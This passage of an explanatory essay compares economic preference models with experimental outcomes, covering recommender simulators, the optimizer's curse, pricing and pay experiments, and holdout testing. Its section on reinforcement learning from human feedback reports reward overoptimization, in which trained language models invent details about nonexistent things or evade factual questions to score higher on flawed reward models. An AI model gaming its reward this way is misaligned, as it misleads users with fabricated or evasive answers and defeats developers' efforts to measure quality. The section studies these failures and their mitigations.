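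The simulated customers also reacted much more strongly than real ones. To correct this, the researchers compared simulated and real clicks from before each test and used the comparison to adjust the later predictions. In 16 experiments, the adjustment cut the squared error by a factor of about 77, after allowing for noise in the A/B tests. But most of the real effects were close to zero, so shrinking every prediction toward zero would also have reduced the error a lot. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the simulation got better at ranking the banners.

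*SimGym* (Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues, 2026) reported more encouraging results from the e-commerce company Shopify. Simulated shoppers browsed old and new designs of 20 online shops. For 69% of the shops, their behavior correctly predicted whether the share of real visitors adding something to their cart would rise or fall, and the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.64. When the simulated shoppers had no memory of what they had already done on the site, the predictions were right for only 55% of the shops.

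With only 20 shops, the 69% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so it is barely distinguishable from chance. The real shops had not run A/B tests, so Castelo and colleagues compared behavior before and after each redesign, excluding shops where promotions, seasons or price changes might have affected sales. They also kept only shops with a measurable change, which makes the direction of the effect easier to check than in Amazon's tests, where many effects were close to zero.

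Simulations of recommendation policies have had fewer detailed tests. In *SimUSER*, Bougie and Watanabe (2025) used 55 A/B tests on a food recommendation platform and found that their simulated users predicted the number of pages people visited better than two earlier simulators did. They then used the simulation to choose settings for the recommender. They report that people visited an average of 3.87 pages with these settings, compared with 3.21 under the original system and 3.26 with settings chosen using a standard offline accuracy score.

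*AlignUSER* (2026) reports a higher correlation than SimUSER, also on 55 tests from a food platform. If these are the same tests, researchers have used them to evaluate successive simulators, so they are no longer a fresh holdout sample. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) adds details such as when, where and why someone is using the service, and reports that settings chosen with its simulation improved real engagement.

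### When clicks are not what matters

An offline method can predict a policy's click rate correctly and still lead a company to choose the wrong policy. Suppose readers visit a news site 20 times a month and click on a recommendation during 10% of visits, for an average of two clicks a month. The offline method predicts that a new policy favoring exaggerated headlines will raise the click rate to 12%, and a two-week A/B test confirms it. But disappointed readers gradually cut their visits to 16 a month, which lowers their average to 1.92 clicks a month.

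In this example, the company would need to measure whether people return, or ask whether they were satisfied, and then learn how those outcomes depend on what it shows. Better click predictions would not have helped, and pursuing clicks harder could make the problem worse, which is a form of overoptimization.

Even within a single visit, some outcomes are much easier to predict than others. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) compares offline scores with the results of several past A/B tests at the image-sharing company. The scores were "extremely predictive" of how often people enlarged an image or clicked through to its source, but they did not predict well how often people saved an image, which was the company's main measure of its rankings.

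*Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025), a study from the German online retailer OTTO, introduces an offline measure called OD@20, which predicted how often a click led to a purchase. To predict units sold, the paper proposes multiplying OD@20 by recall, the share of relevant items that appear among the top 20 recommendations. Among the best available policies, giving up some OD@20 for more recall was the more efficient way to sell more units. A team that chose policies by OD@20 alone could therefore raise purchases per click but sell fewer units than it could have.

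Clicks and other outcomes can also improve together. On the Swiss news site, context-tree recommendations raised the click-through rate and increased the length of visits by a factor of 2.5. But longer visits, 30-second streams and full shopping carts don't show whether people will still use the service a year later. In *Offline Performance vs. Subjective Quality Experience*, Jannach and Lerche (2017) cite several studies suggesting that the most accurate models do not necessarily give users the best experience. They compared offline scores for video game recommendations with people's opinions of the recommendations, which an A/B test of clicks would not measure.

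### Results that companies choose to publish

Companies run far more A/B tests than they report, and they choose which comparisons to publish. In *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, Hidasi and Czapp (2023) point out that outsiders can't check how a company set up its tests or verify the results, because the systems are proprietary. The Criteo, Spotify and Amazon studies all used their companies' own data.

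This could bias the published record in either direction. A company has reason to publicize a simulator that works, especially if it sells the product, and little reason to describe one it has abandoned. But a surprising failure, like the popular stories on the Swiss news site, may also be easier to publish than an offline score that worked as expected. Amazon's researchers published an unflattering result about their own simulator, so companies don't hide every failure, but outsiders can't tell how many similar results remain unpublished.

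## Optimizing an inferred reward beyond the tested conditions

Preference models are often used to choose a policy, not just to forecast the effects of one already proposed. Companies predict clicks so that they can choose what to recommend, a government may want the best tax schedule, and an employer may want the best pay plan. The usual argument for using a model this way is that it predicted how people responded to a modest change, so it must have captured what they want, and the policy with the highest score in the model is therefore the one to adopt.

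This argument has two gaps. First, different rewards can imply the same response to one change but different responses to the next. The retirement models forecast the response to the 1982 bonus reasonably well but gave different predictions about Social Security. Second, the argument holds only if the model is as accurate about its top-ranked policy as about any other. In a forecast test, someone picks the policy without consulting the model, as the employer did with the 1982 bonus. An optimizer instead searches for the policy with the highest predicted score, which may be high because the policy is good or because the model overestimates it.

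### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a company compares ten pay plans, each of which would earn it 100. The forecasts are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the ten forecasts will average about 115, so if the company adopts the plan with that forecast, it will expect to earn about 115 but will earn only 100.

| Plans compared | Highest forecast, on average | Actual result |
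|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 115 | 100 |
| 100 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 132 | 100 |

A model's forecast for the plan it ranks highest is almost always too high, even when its errors average zero across all plans, a problem decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. The model would still pass a test on randomly chosen plans, because the average error there would be zero.

In this example, the company earns less than it expected but loses nothing by its choice, because all the plans are equally good. The choice can cost it money if the model is less accurate about unfamiliar plans. Suppose ten plans resemble the current one, earn 100 each and have forecast errors with a standard deviation of 2. Ten very different plans earn only 95 each, but their forecast errors have a standard deviation of 10. About nine times in ten, one of the unfamiliar plans has the highest forecast. The company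 then expects to earn about 111 but earns 95, when a familiar plan would have earned 100.

### Paying salespeople without quotas

A few companies have put model-designed policies into practice. One was a contact-lens maker that paid its 87 sales agents a salary plus a commission on quarterly sales above a quota and below a ceiling. The company adjusted both limits according to each agent's past sales. *Has Dynamic Programming Improved Decision Making?* (Rust, 2018) describes Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair's study of the agents' monthly sales. Sales were low early in each quarter and jumped when agents came close to their quotas. Some agents' sales fell at the end of the quarter, perhaps because they had met the quota or given up on it.

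Misra and Nair fitted a dynamic model of how each agent weighed income against effort, then used it to compare other pay plans. The model allowed a separate plan for each agent, but the company worried about morale and discrimination, so Misra and Nair recommended a single plan with no quotas or ceilings. The company introduced it in January 2009, and revenue rose by 9%, or about $12 million a year. Misra and Nair reported that the agents' behavior changed as predicted, and Pathak and Shi list the study among the few earlier checks of this kind.

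Rust calls it the most successful application of its type, but it had no control group, so the 9% gain also includes the effect of anything else that changed that year. Rust argues that the true gain was probably larger because the new plan began in a deep recession, which is plausible if people buy fewer contact lenses in a recession. The adopted plan was also simpler than the best one the model could have produced, so its success is weak evidence of how a fully optimized plan would perform.

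The new plan required fairly limited extrapolation, because the data already showed how the same agents worked with and without a commission. Under the old plan, agents earned a commission on every sale between the quota and the ceiling, and nothing extra above the ceiling. A plan that paid agents according to their rank among colleagues would have been riskier, because the model didn't include rivalry or a sense of fairness.

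### Prices for a hiring website

ZipRecruiter, a website that matches employers with job seekers, charged small employers $99 a month in 2015. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) describes two experiments on its prices. In September 2015, the company showed each of 7,867 potential customers a price picked at random from ten between $19 and $399. The researchers fitted a logit model in which the appeal of the service and the effect of price both depended on what employers said about themselves when registering.

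According to the model, the best single price was $327, which would raise revenue per potential customer by 55%. The best personalized prices ranged from $126 to $6,292. About a quarter of them were above $399, the highest price anyone had seen in September.

The optimizer's curse would lead one to expect those extreme prices. In a logit model where serving another customer costs nothing, the best price is inversely proportional to the customer's estimated sensitivity to price. Underestimating that sensitivity by half therefore doubles the recommended price, and underestimating it by 90% makes the price ten times too high. As a result, the highest prices tend to go to customers whose sensitivity the model has underestimated. In 6% of the simulated estimates, customers appeared to prefer higher prices, and the researchers had to override the model.

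ZipRecruiter's managers refused to charge more than $499. They chose $249 as the single price, partly because similar services charged about that much. In November, the company randomly assigned new customers to $99, $249 or a personalized price.

| | $99 | $249 | Personalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted share who buy | 26% | 15% | 14% |
| Actual share | 23% | 15% | 15% |
| Predicted revenue per potential customer | $25.50 | $38.37 | $41.05 |
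| Actual revenue | $22.57 | $37.79 | $41.59 |

The forecasts were very accurate at the new prices and least accurate at the old one, so the model understated the gains. It implied revenue increases of 50% at $249 and 61% with personalized prices, but the actual increases were 67% and 84%. The evidence that personalized prices beat $249 is weaker, since a difference that large could arise by chance about 7% of the time.

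The company could have forecast the effect of charging $249 without a preference model, because it had already tried that price in September. Multiplying each price by the share of people who bought at it gives revenue per person offered that price, about $42 at $249 and $24 at $99. The model's forecast was much more accurate than this calculation at $249 and somewhat less accurate at $99. A simple average would not have been enough to forecast the effect of personalized prices.

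The November experiment is good evidence for the model between $99 and $499. It did not test the model's own optimum of $327 or any of the prices in the thousands. The optimum also depends on what the company counts. When Dubé and Misra made a rough allowance for customers who renew, the best single price fell from $327 to $261. (Chicago Booth's *Data Privacy Is for the Privileged* notes that Misra became an adviser to ZipRecruiter after the experiment.)

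Online advertising offers similar evidence. Ostrovsky and Schwarz's *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (2010) used auction theory to set minimum bids in a randomly chosen group of Yahoo's auctions, and revenue rose substantially. *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* tested more directly whether a model could locate the optimum. After one field experiment, the researchers fitted a model of how advertisers bid and used it to calculate the best minimum bids. In a final experiment, revenue tended to be highest near those values.

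### A rental car that is never replaced

The optimal policy under a model can lie far outside the data even when the model fits well. *The Flat Rental Puzzle* (Cho and Rust, 2010) studied a car rental company that replaced its cars after about 2.7 years. Over that range, maintenance costs did not rise noticeably with age, and older cars rented for as much as newer ones. If both patterns continued forever, the most profitable policy would be never to replace a car.

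Cho and Rust did not believe this, so they added pessimistic assumptions for cars with more than 130,000 kilometers. They assumed that by 265,000 kilometers, maintenance would cost about five times as much and customers would pay half as much. Under these assumptions, the model's best policy was to keep cars for about five years. Profits would rise by 18% to 139%, depending on the type of car, or by 6% to 101% under even more pessimistic assumptions. The five-year figure came largely from the researchers' guesses about old cars, since the company had hardly any.

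The company agreed to try discounts on cars over two years old at four locations. Revenue there rose by 12.4% from the year before, compared with 7.5% at six similar locations without the discounts. The trial also disproved the model's assumption that customers would use new and old cars as before. Revenue from older cars quadrupled, while revenue from newer ones fell by 16%. When Cho and Rust updated the model, its recommendations hardly changed because these effects roughly canceled out.

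The trial showed that discounts need not reduce revenue, but its older cars averaged only about two and a half years old, so it could not show whether customers would rent a five-year-old car. Rust later listed the company among those that had not adopted the recommended policy. The predicted benefits of the redesigned PROGRESA payments are also untested, as they come from the same model that proposed the redesign.

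### Pushing a learned reward too far

Developers of language models optimize inferred preferences much harder than these companies did. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to people's comparisons, then train the language model to write responses that score highly on it. This can work very well. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to a 175-billion-parameter model without comparable training.

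Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens as the training continues. Asking people to judge every stage would have been expensive, so they used a stronger "gold" reward model instead of human judges. They trained weaker reward models to imitate it, optimized against those, and tracked the gold score. Both scores rose at first, but then the gold score peaked and fell while the weaker model's score kept rising, a pattern called overoptimization.

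One of their methods was best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The formula they fitted for it, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives in an equivalent form, is

$$R_{\text{gold}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the responses have moved from those of the original model. α is how quickly quality improves at first, and β is how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement as *d* grows. Quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a similar curve with log *d* in place of *d* inside the brackets. Both coefficients changed predictably with the size of the reward model. Later work found the same pattern in methods that train on comparisons directly,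 without a separate reward model.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example that shows where the peak comes from. A language model can give three responses to a prompt: a good one (quality 0.9) and a mediocre one (quality 0.6), each with probability 49%, and a bad one (quality 0.4) with probability 2%. The learned reward is 0.6 times quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature, which is 1 for the bad response and 0 for the others, so the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Training multiplies each response's probability by exp(β × reward), where β is the strength of optimization, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

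| Strength | Share of bad responses | Average reward | Average quality | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 | 92% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 | 56% |
| 20 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 | 8% |
| 30 | 45% | 0.58 | 0.67 | 1% |
| 50 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0% |

The last column shows how often the reward correctly ranks two different responses from the language model at that stage. Mild optimization mostly replaces mediocre responses with good ones, which the reward correctly ranks higher. Once the mediocre responses are gone, further optimization can only replace good responses with bad ones.

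This is a case of Goodhart's law, economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. The reward model consistently overvalues one feature, and training makes that feature common. This error isn't random, unlike the one in the pay-plan example.

Optimizing an imperfect reward does not always reduce quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that scores every response too high by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so selecting the highest-scoring of many responses does no harm. It also cites work showing that quality can rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The result depends on whether the errors favor responses that optimization can reach.

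Large errors of this kind still appear in recent experiments. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained three families of language models against two reward models of equal accuracy. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in reward had no matching gain in quality, as measured by stronger reward models. Quality leveled off instead of falling.

Neither reward model checked facts, and each led to a different problem. One gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, and language models trained on it invented details about nonexistent things in 97% to 100% of tests. The other gave higher scores to signs of diligence, and models trained on it evaded between 67% and 98% of factual questions. The two reward models had equal accuracy, so a developer could not have used accuracy to predict which problem would occur.

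### Accuracy before training and results after it

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons, much as economists use a holdout sample. This can mislead them, as the example above shows. The reward ranks 92% of pairs of the original responses correctly, and that accuracy would stay the same however badly the trained model behaved. On pairs of the trained model's own responses at strength 20, the reward would rank 8% correctly.

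*RewardBench 2* (2025) compares reward models' scores on a benchmark with the quality of the language models trained with them. Low scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. Results were much worse when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts or built from a different base model than the language model.

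*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that a reward model's accuracy on the same benchmark correlated negatively with the performance of the language model trained with it. Accuracy on prompts from the training set predicted that performance substantially better. Benchmarks therefore seem useful for rejecting bad reward models but much less useful for choosing among decent ones.

Some reward models write out their reasoning before giving a score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that they do better than other reward models on validation tasks, but that this advantage shrinks during training and often reverses.

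Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model that ranks every response correctly but gives them all nearly the same score provides little training signal toward the better ones. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) therefore examines how much a reward model's scores vary as well as how accurate they are.

### How far a causal model can be trusted

Many economists argue that these failures come from models that only record correlations. On this view, a structural model describes why people act as they do, so it can predict behavior in conditions nobody has observed. A supporter could add that the reward model that encouraged invented details had learned only that people tend to prefer specific answers. If it had learned that people prefer specific answers because they want information, it would not have rewarded false answers.

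The contact-lens and hiring-website studies support this argument, since both models recommended policies that nobody had tried in that form, and both policies raised revenue. But ZipRecruiter's prices also show the argument's limits. The company had assigned prices at random, so the model's estimates of how price affects purchases were causal, yet the model recommended charging $6,292. The company had tested prices only from $19 to $399, and above that the forecast relied on the assumed shape of the logit curve. The rental company's costs raise the same difficulty, because knowing that age causes wear does not tell a researcher how much a ten-year-old car will cost to maintain.

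Whether a successful test supports a model's forecast under new conditions depends on whether the forecast relies on quantities that could be estimated from the data. Some skeptics would limit that support to the range of conditions tested, but applied strictly, this would rule out too much. It would exclude forecasts about personalized prices at ZipRecruiter, where nobody had received one before, and about BART, which had no counterpart in the earlier data. It would also exclude forecasts about any new response from a language model, since every such response is in some sense outside the data. ZipRecruiter had tried prices above and below $327, so the logit curve is unlikely to be far wrong at that price, whereas almost any forecast at $6,292 is compatible with the data.

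A causal model can therefore show which parts of the old evidence still apply, but it cannot supply the missing evidence about preferences or costs at the extremes, where optimization often leads.

### Staying close, allowing for error and retesting

The simplest precaution is to limit how far the optimizer can go. ZipRecruiter's $499 cap lowered the predicted revenue from $46.57 to $42.21 per potential customer, which was still 8% more than the best single price would bring in. Developers of language models commonly reduce the reward by a penalty for KL divergence. In the three-response example, a larger penalty corresponds to a lower strength. The size of the penalty is hard to choose from the reward alone, because quality peaks at a strength of about 11 but the average reward rises all the way down the table.

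Another approach is to avoid policies whose forecasts are uncertain. In the second pay-plan example, the company could subtract two standard deviations from each forecast before comparing them. It would then choose one of the familiar plans about nine times in ten, instead of one in ten. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* discusses a similar idea for language models, which is to look for a policy that does well under a range of plausible rewards.

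This works only if researchers know how large their errors could be. Dubé and Misra found that two standard methods greatly understated the uncertainty in their forecasts. A company that relied on either method would have been overconfident even after subtracting two standard deviations. Comparing several reward models also won't reveal an error they all share. If the people who compare responses don't check facts, every reward model trained on their judgments may overvalue made-up claims that are stated confidently.

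Researchers can also optimize in small stages, measuring what people do and refitting the model after each one, so that data replace part of the extrapolation each time. ZipRecruiter's November experiment was one such stage. Its results could have justified trying $599 next, with far less at risk than a jump to $6,292.

Evidence from language models suggests that the stages may have to be short. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) repeatedly updated a reward model to match the judgments of a stronger "expert" model. When the reward model learned only from the expert's numerical scores, each update brought it back into agreement with the expert, but within 200 training steps the language model was overoptimizing again. Reward models that also learned from the expert's written feedback were considerably more robust. According to *Reward Hacking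 in the Era of Large Models*, retraining on new human feedback slows overoptimization, but each round brings a smaller improvement.

Wang and colleagues audited language models' responses and penalized the models when an audit found that a high reward did not reflect real quality. For the same expected penalty, frequent audits with mild penalties worked better than rare audits with severe ones. Auditing random responses was as efficient as targeting suspicious ones, which helps developers who don't know what kind of error to look for.

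Retesting can also fail if it measures the wrong outcome or ends too soon. In the September experiment, 38% of the customers who paid $99 stayed for at least four months, compared with 27% of those who paid $249. A test that counted only first purchases would miss this difference. Staged tests also suit monthly prices better than pension reforms, whose full effects take decades to appear. For such reforms, staying close to past experience may be the only practical safeguard.

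### Whether the choices served people well

A model that predicts every choice correctly can still be used in ways that leave people worse off. ZipRecruiter wanted the prices that earned it the most, and every customer in the test groups paid at least the old price. Dubé and Misra also compared the model's best personalized prices with a single price of $327. About 63% of customers would pay less with personalized prices, but customers as a whole would lose 25% of their surplus (the value they place on the service minus what they pay). Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight one gives the customers who gain, who tend to be smaller firms.

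Consumer surplus assumes that people's choices show what is good for them. But a model could perfectly predict that a worker will stay in a job he dislikes, even if he stays because he overestimates the penalty for retiring early. Similarly, a language model's reward model could match people's judgments exactly and still reward an invented answer that fooled them. Most of the overoptimization experiments would not detect this, because they measure quality with another reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends adding human judgments, safety tests and deliberately difficult prompts.

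Rust considers welfare much harder to measure than profit. For example, MaxiFi is financial planning software that calculates how much a household should save and spend over a lifetime. Rust suggests that a proper test of it would follow users and nonusers for many years, and that even then it is unclear how to compare their well-being. For now, Rust estimates the software's value from its subscriptions, which about 100,000 people buy at $99 a year. This again means inferring a benefit from a choice, and the company's founder does not know how many subscribers follow the advice.

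## How often the tests pass

The 2023 survey by Todd and Wolpin has the best available list of tests. Its six tables cover 24 studies that combine an economic model with an experiment or a policy reform. Twelve of the studies tested the model on data kept out of the estimation. Six of these models passed, two had mixed results, two failed, and the results for the other two are unclear.

A model passes if its forecasts were close to the measured behavior for all the main groups and outcomes, or if researchers describe them as close and report no important miss. The result is mixed if some forecasts were close and others were clearly wrong, and a failure if most were clearly wrong. When a study tried several versions of a model, the verdict is for the version that predicted best.

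The first 12 rows of the table come from the survey. The other 15 are the main tests from elsewhere in which real people faced new prices, rules or options. The table omits route models because researchers have rarely tested them on real road closures, and the robot tests because their demonstrators were simulated. Most offline tests of recommender systems are not comparable because they predict clicks without using estimated preferences.

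| Test | Forecast compared with outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| School grants, rural Mexico | Fairly close for girls, mostly too high for boys | Mixed |
| School grants, Mexico and Ecuador | Described as reliable | Pass |
| Teacher pay, India | Described as accurate | Pass |
| Cash grants and food, urban Mexico | Food's share of spending rose instead of falling | Fail |
| Earnings supplement, Canada | Close in British Columbia, far too high in New Brunswick | Mixed |
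| Welfare reform, Minnesota and Vermont | In Minnesota, at most 12.5 points of a 22.6-point rise in welfare receipt | Fail |
| Welfare benefits, Texas | Described as plausible | Unclear |
| Welfare benefits, Quebec | Predicted the changes in employment and welfare use | Pass |
| Income and childcare subsidies, Wisconsin | Accuracy not described | Unclear |
| Housing vouchers, Boston | Described as successful | Pass |
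| Village credit, Thailand | No statistically significant difference | Pass |
| Contraception, Mozambique | 4.8 points predicted, 4.4 measured | Pass |
| Rent subsidies, Phoenix and Pittsburgh | Described as quite close | Pass |
| New train line, San Francisco | 12.3% of commuters predicted, 6.8% actual | Fail |
| Hospital closures, United States | Too few patients at the main substitute | Mixed |
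| Retirement bonus, American company | Large response predicted, but too many early departures | Mixed |
| Pension reform, Netherlands | 2.7 years predicted, 2.6 actual | Pass |
| Tax cuts, Norway | Described as performing well | Pass |
| School choice, Boston | Good for some outcomes, poor for unassigned children | Mixed |
| School vouchers, India | Best model predicted too few acceptances | Mixed |
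| Airline mergers, 1980s | Average error of 9 points or more | Fail |
| Motor oil and syrup mergers | No model accurate for both | Mixed |
| Tampon and pad merger | Rises of about 1% predicted, 5% and 8% actual | Fail |
| Painkiller merger, Sweden | Average price fairly close, market shares wrong | Mixed |
| 101 consumer-goods mergers | Too high, but useful for finding large rises | Mixed |
| Sales commissions, contact lenses | Behavior changed as predicted | Pass |
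| Prices for a hiring website | Sales within about a point at the new prices | Pass |

Leaving out the unclear cases, 11 of 25 tests passed (44%), nine were mixed and five failed. The pass rate was 60% for the survey's studies and 33% for the rest.

Differences in the available detail may explain part of this gap. For five of the six studies that passed in the survey, Todd and Wolpin describe the match in words, without giving the predicted and measured effects side by side. Their own study of school grants would also seem to pass if a reader knew only that it forecast attendance levels accurately.

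### Rent, teachers, vouchers and contraception

*Moving and Housing Expenditure* (Venti and Wise, 1982) compared a model with experimental results for low-income renters in Phoenix and Pittsburgh. It used a similar model to the 1985 rent-subsidy test that Todd and Wolpin regard as the first of its kind, but came earlier. Some families received a payment only if they spent at least a set amount on rent, which often meant moving. In the model, a family moves if the gain outweighs the trouble, and the average family would give up $60 a month to avoid moving.

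Venti and Wise estimated these preferences from families with no subsidy and found that the predictions matched the experimental results quite closely. They blamed most of the remaining gap on the experiment. Families who knew they would not move were less likely to enroll and more likely to drop out, which made the subsidy look more effective than it was. Venti and Wise concluded that the model might be more reliable than the experiment. They may have been right, but a test is weak if researchers can blame the experiment whenever its results differ from the model's predictions.

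A charity in rural India paid teachers by attendance in 60 schools chosen at random from 120. These teachers photographed themselves with their students at the start and end of each day, using cameras that recorded the time. They earned 500 rupees a month plus 50 for each day worked beyond the tenth, while teachers in the other schools earned a flat 1,000. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) report in *Incentives Work* that absences fell by 21 percentage points.

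The pay formula helped Duflo and colleagues measure how teachers responded to money. A teacher who has worked only five days by late in the month can no longer reach an eleventh day, so working more earns nothing extra. On the first day of the next month, the incentive returns. The researchers estimated a dynamic model of the daily decision to work, using teachers with the new pay, and then used it to predict attendance under the flat salary.

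The forecasts were accurate, and the researchers concluded that the cameras had little effect beyond the pay. However, the test checks two assumptions together, and errors in them could cancel out. If the model overestimated the response to money, it would predict too little attendance in the schools with flat pay. If the cameras themselves also raised attendance, ignoring that effect would make the prediction too high. Duflo and colleagues also used the held-out schools to choose among versions of the model, so those schools were not an entirely fresh test.

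Galiani, Murphy and Pantano studied where 541 low-income Boston households chose to live during an experiment called Moving to Opportunity. One group received rent vouchers that for the first year worked only in neighborhoods with a poverty rate below 10%. Another received vouchers that worked anywhere, and a third received none. They estimated preferences from the households with restricted vouchers and those with none, then correctly predicted the moves and neighborhood choices of the households with unrestricted vouchers.

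This design is useful because researchers can estimate the model on one random change and test it on another. Galiani and Pantano recommend it whenever an experiment has several groups. But in this test, the estimation data already showed how households used a restricted voucher, and even those households could move anywhere after a year. The model therefore did not have to predict people's response to vouchers without any data on voucher use.

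In Mozambique, Miller, de Paula and Valente asked 584 women about their contraceptive choices and how likely they thought they were to become pregnant. Many underestimated the risk. The researchers fitted a nested logit to the women's answers, then told a randomly chosen group the actual risk. Among women who had underestimated it, the model predicted that the information would raise the share intending to use contraception by 4.8 percentage points. The measured rise was 4.4 points.

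With so few women, chance could easily change the measured rise by a point or more, so the close match is partly luck. The experiment also measured what women said they intended to do, and they may not all have followed through.

### Why the pass rate may be too high

Researchers usually choose both the model and the data to hold out, and they can often see the held-out data while they work. Suppose a bad model has a 20% chance of matching the outcome by luck. A researcher who tries ten independent versions has an 89% chance of finding at least one that matches. In practice, versions of a model resemble one another, so the chance is lower, but a match found this way is still weaker evidence for the model than it appears.

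Counting only the best version of each model similarly makes the table's pass rates generous. In the Indian teacher study and the Dutch pension study, comparing predictions with the outcome both tested the model and helped identify its best version. Counting both studies as mixed would lower the overall pass rate from 44% to 36%.

Researchers may also be less likely to publish a failed test. Suppose half of all tests pass, and 80% of the passes but only 30% of the failures get published. Then 73% of published tests would be passes. The actual publication rates are unknown. Angelucci and Attanasio published their failed forecast of food spending, but they had an interesting explanation for it, and an unexplained failure may be harder to publish.

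Predictions also match the measured effect more easily when that effect is imprecise. In the Mexican experiment, the effect for boys was so uncertain that it was statistically compatible with both the model's forecasts and a forecast of no effect. In Thailand, the model passed because its predictions did not differ significantly from the measured effects, which is more likely with a small or noisy sample.

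Joseph Kaboski and Robert Townsend's Thai model did make one surprising prediction that came true. The government gave each of almost 80,000 villages a million baht, about $25,000, to lend to residents. The model predicted that consumption would rise by more than the amount of the fund. Households save partly for emergencies, so if they know they can borrow, they can spend some of those savings. Predicting this correctly is better evidence for the model than predicting only that easier credit would raise spending.

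When the held-out group is not random, researchers can also explain away a failure. Galiani and Pantano consider Keane and Wolpin's forecasts for Texas a success, but say that a failure could have meant either a bad model or something unusual about Texas. This caution is reasonable, but it should apply to successes too, because an unusual feature of Texas could cancel out an error in the model.

The count also depends on the standard of accuracy. The survey describes some forecasts as "reliable", some as "plausible" and others as not statistically different from the outcome. If plausible forecasts count as accurate, Texas moves from unclear to pass. Requiring every forecast to beat a no-change baseline could change the count greatly, but many of the studies do not report that comparison.

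These problems mostly make the pass rate too high, but the table could also understate how useful the models are. A model gets a mixed verdict for any clear error, even if its forecast would have helped a government make a better decision. The painkiller forecast, for example, was wrong about market shares but correctly predicted a large price rise.

### A policymaker and two modelers

Withholding data makes a model less precise, because it is estimated from fewer people. Under standard Bayesian statistics, which uses data to update the probability that each model is right, it is best to use the whole sample. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2013), in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, show that withholding can still make sense if modelers want their models to look good.

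In their example, a policymaker has offered 500 families a school subsidy of 2 units and another 500 families no subsidy. The policymaker hires two modelers to predict the effect of a subsidy of 4 units. The modelers disagree about which family characteristic determines attendance, but each assumes that a unit of subsidy has the same effect as a unit of their chosen characteristic. This assumption lets them learn about the subsidy from differences between families. It is like assuming in the Mexican study that a peso of grant has the same effect as a one-peso fall in a child's wage.

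Suppose the policymaker gives the modelers all the data and pays them according to how well their models fit. Each can improve the fit by dropping the assumption and estimating the subsidy's effect separately. Their estimates then nearly equal the simple difference in attendance between the two groups, which the policymaker could have calculated without them. The usual penalties for complicated models do not prevent this, because each modeler reports only the final version and can adjust its starting assumptions to suit the data.

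The policymaker can instead withhold some of the attendance data. Each modeler must assign probabilities to the possible results of the experiment, and is paid based on the logarithm of the probability they gave the actual result. Modelers therefore do best by reporting what they believe. For example, if a modeler believes there is a 70% chance that the subsidy has a large effect, reporting 70% gives an expected score of −0.61, while exaggerating to 90% gives −0.76. After using these forecasts to choose between the models, the policymaker releases the withheld data so that the modelers can update their estimates.

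Schorfheide and Wolpin simulated this arrangement many times. The policymaker made the best predictions by withholding half the sample and giving the modelers data only on families with the subsidy or only on families without it. Giving the modelers much less data made their estimates too imprecise, and giving them much more left the policymaker with too little to tell the models apart.

In the simulations, even with the best split, the policymaker picked the model supported by an honest analysis of all the data only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. When the subsidy had an unusually strong effect, the figure was close to 100%, but it fell to about 85% at best if the modelers received a mix of both groups.

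Withholding data helped mostly by preventing the modelers from dropping their shared assumption that a peso of grant affects schooling as much as a peso of wages. This helped because the assumption was true in the data, which Schorfheide and Wolpin had generated from one of the two models. In a real study it might be false. Attanasio and colleagues concluded that in Mexico a peso of grant affects schooling more than a peso of wages. If so, dropping the assumption would correct the model.

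The arrangement also requires that modelers cannot see the held-out data. Schorfheide and Wolpin knew of no policymaker who had used held-out data to choose a model. In the studies they cite, researchers held out the data themselves, so the argument works only if those researchers behaved as if they had not seen it. Researchers studying vouchers in rural India and school choice in Boston dealt with this problem by publishing their forecasts in advance.

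Galiani and Pantano doubt that universities or journals could enforce such secrecy. Other researchers need the data to check published results, and even announcing that a model failed reveals something about the data. They also think secrecy would slow progress, because researchers would not learn where their models went wrong. They would rather let researchers look at the held-out group and revise their models until they fit both groups.

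Revising a model this way may improve it, but the held-out group is then no longer an independent test. Galiani and Pantano also imagine an institution that checks models against secret data and rejects papers whose models fail. That would prevent researchers from adjusting their models to fit the data, but it would make publication bias worse, because every published model would have passed.

### Predictors without preferences

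A preference model might pass a test and still predict less accurately than a machine-learning algorithm built without assumptions about what people want. In the hospital study, such algorithms predicted more accurately than the preference models, but their advantage was smaller when patients' options changed.

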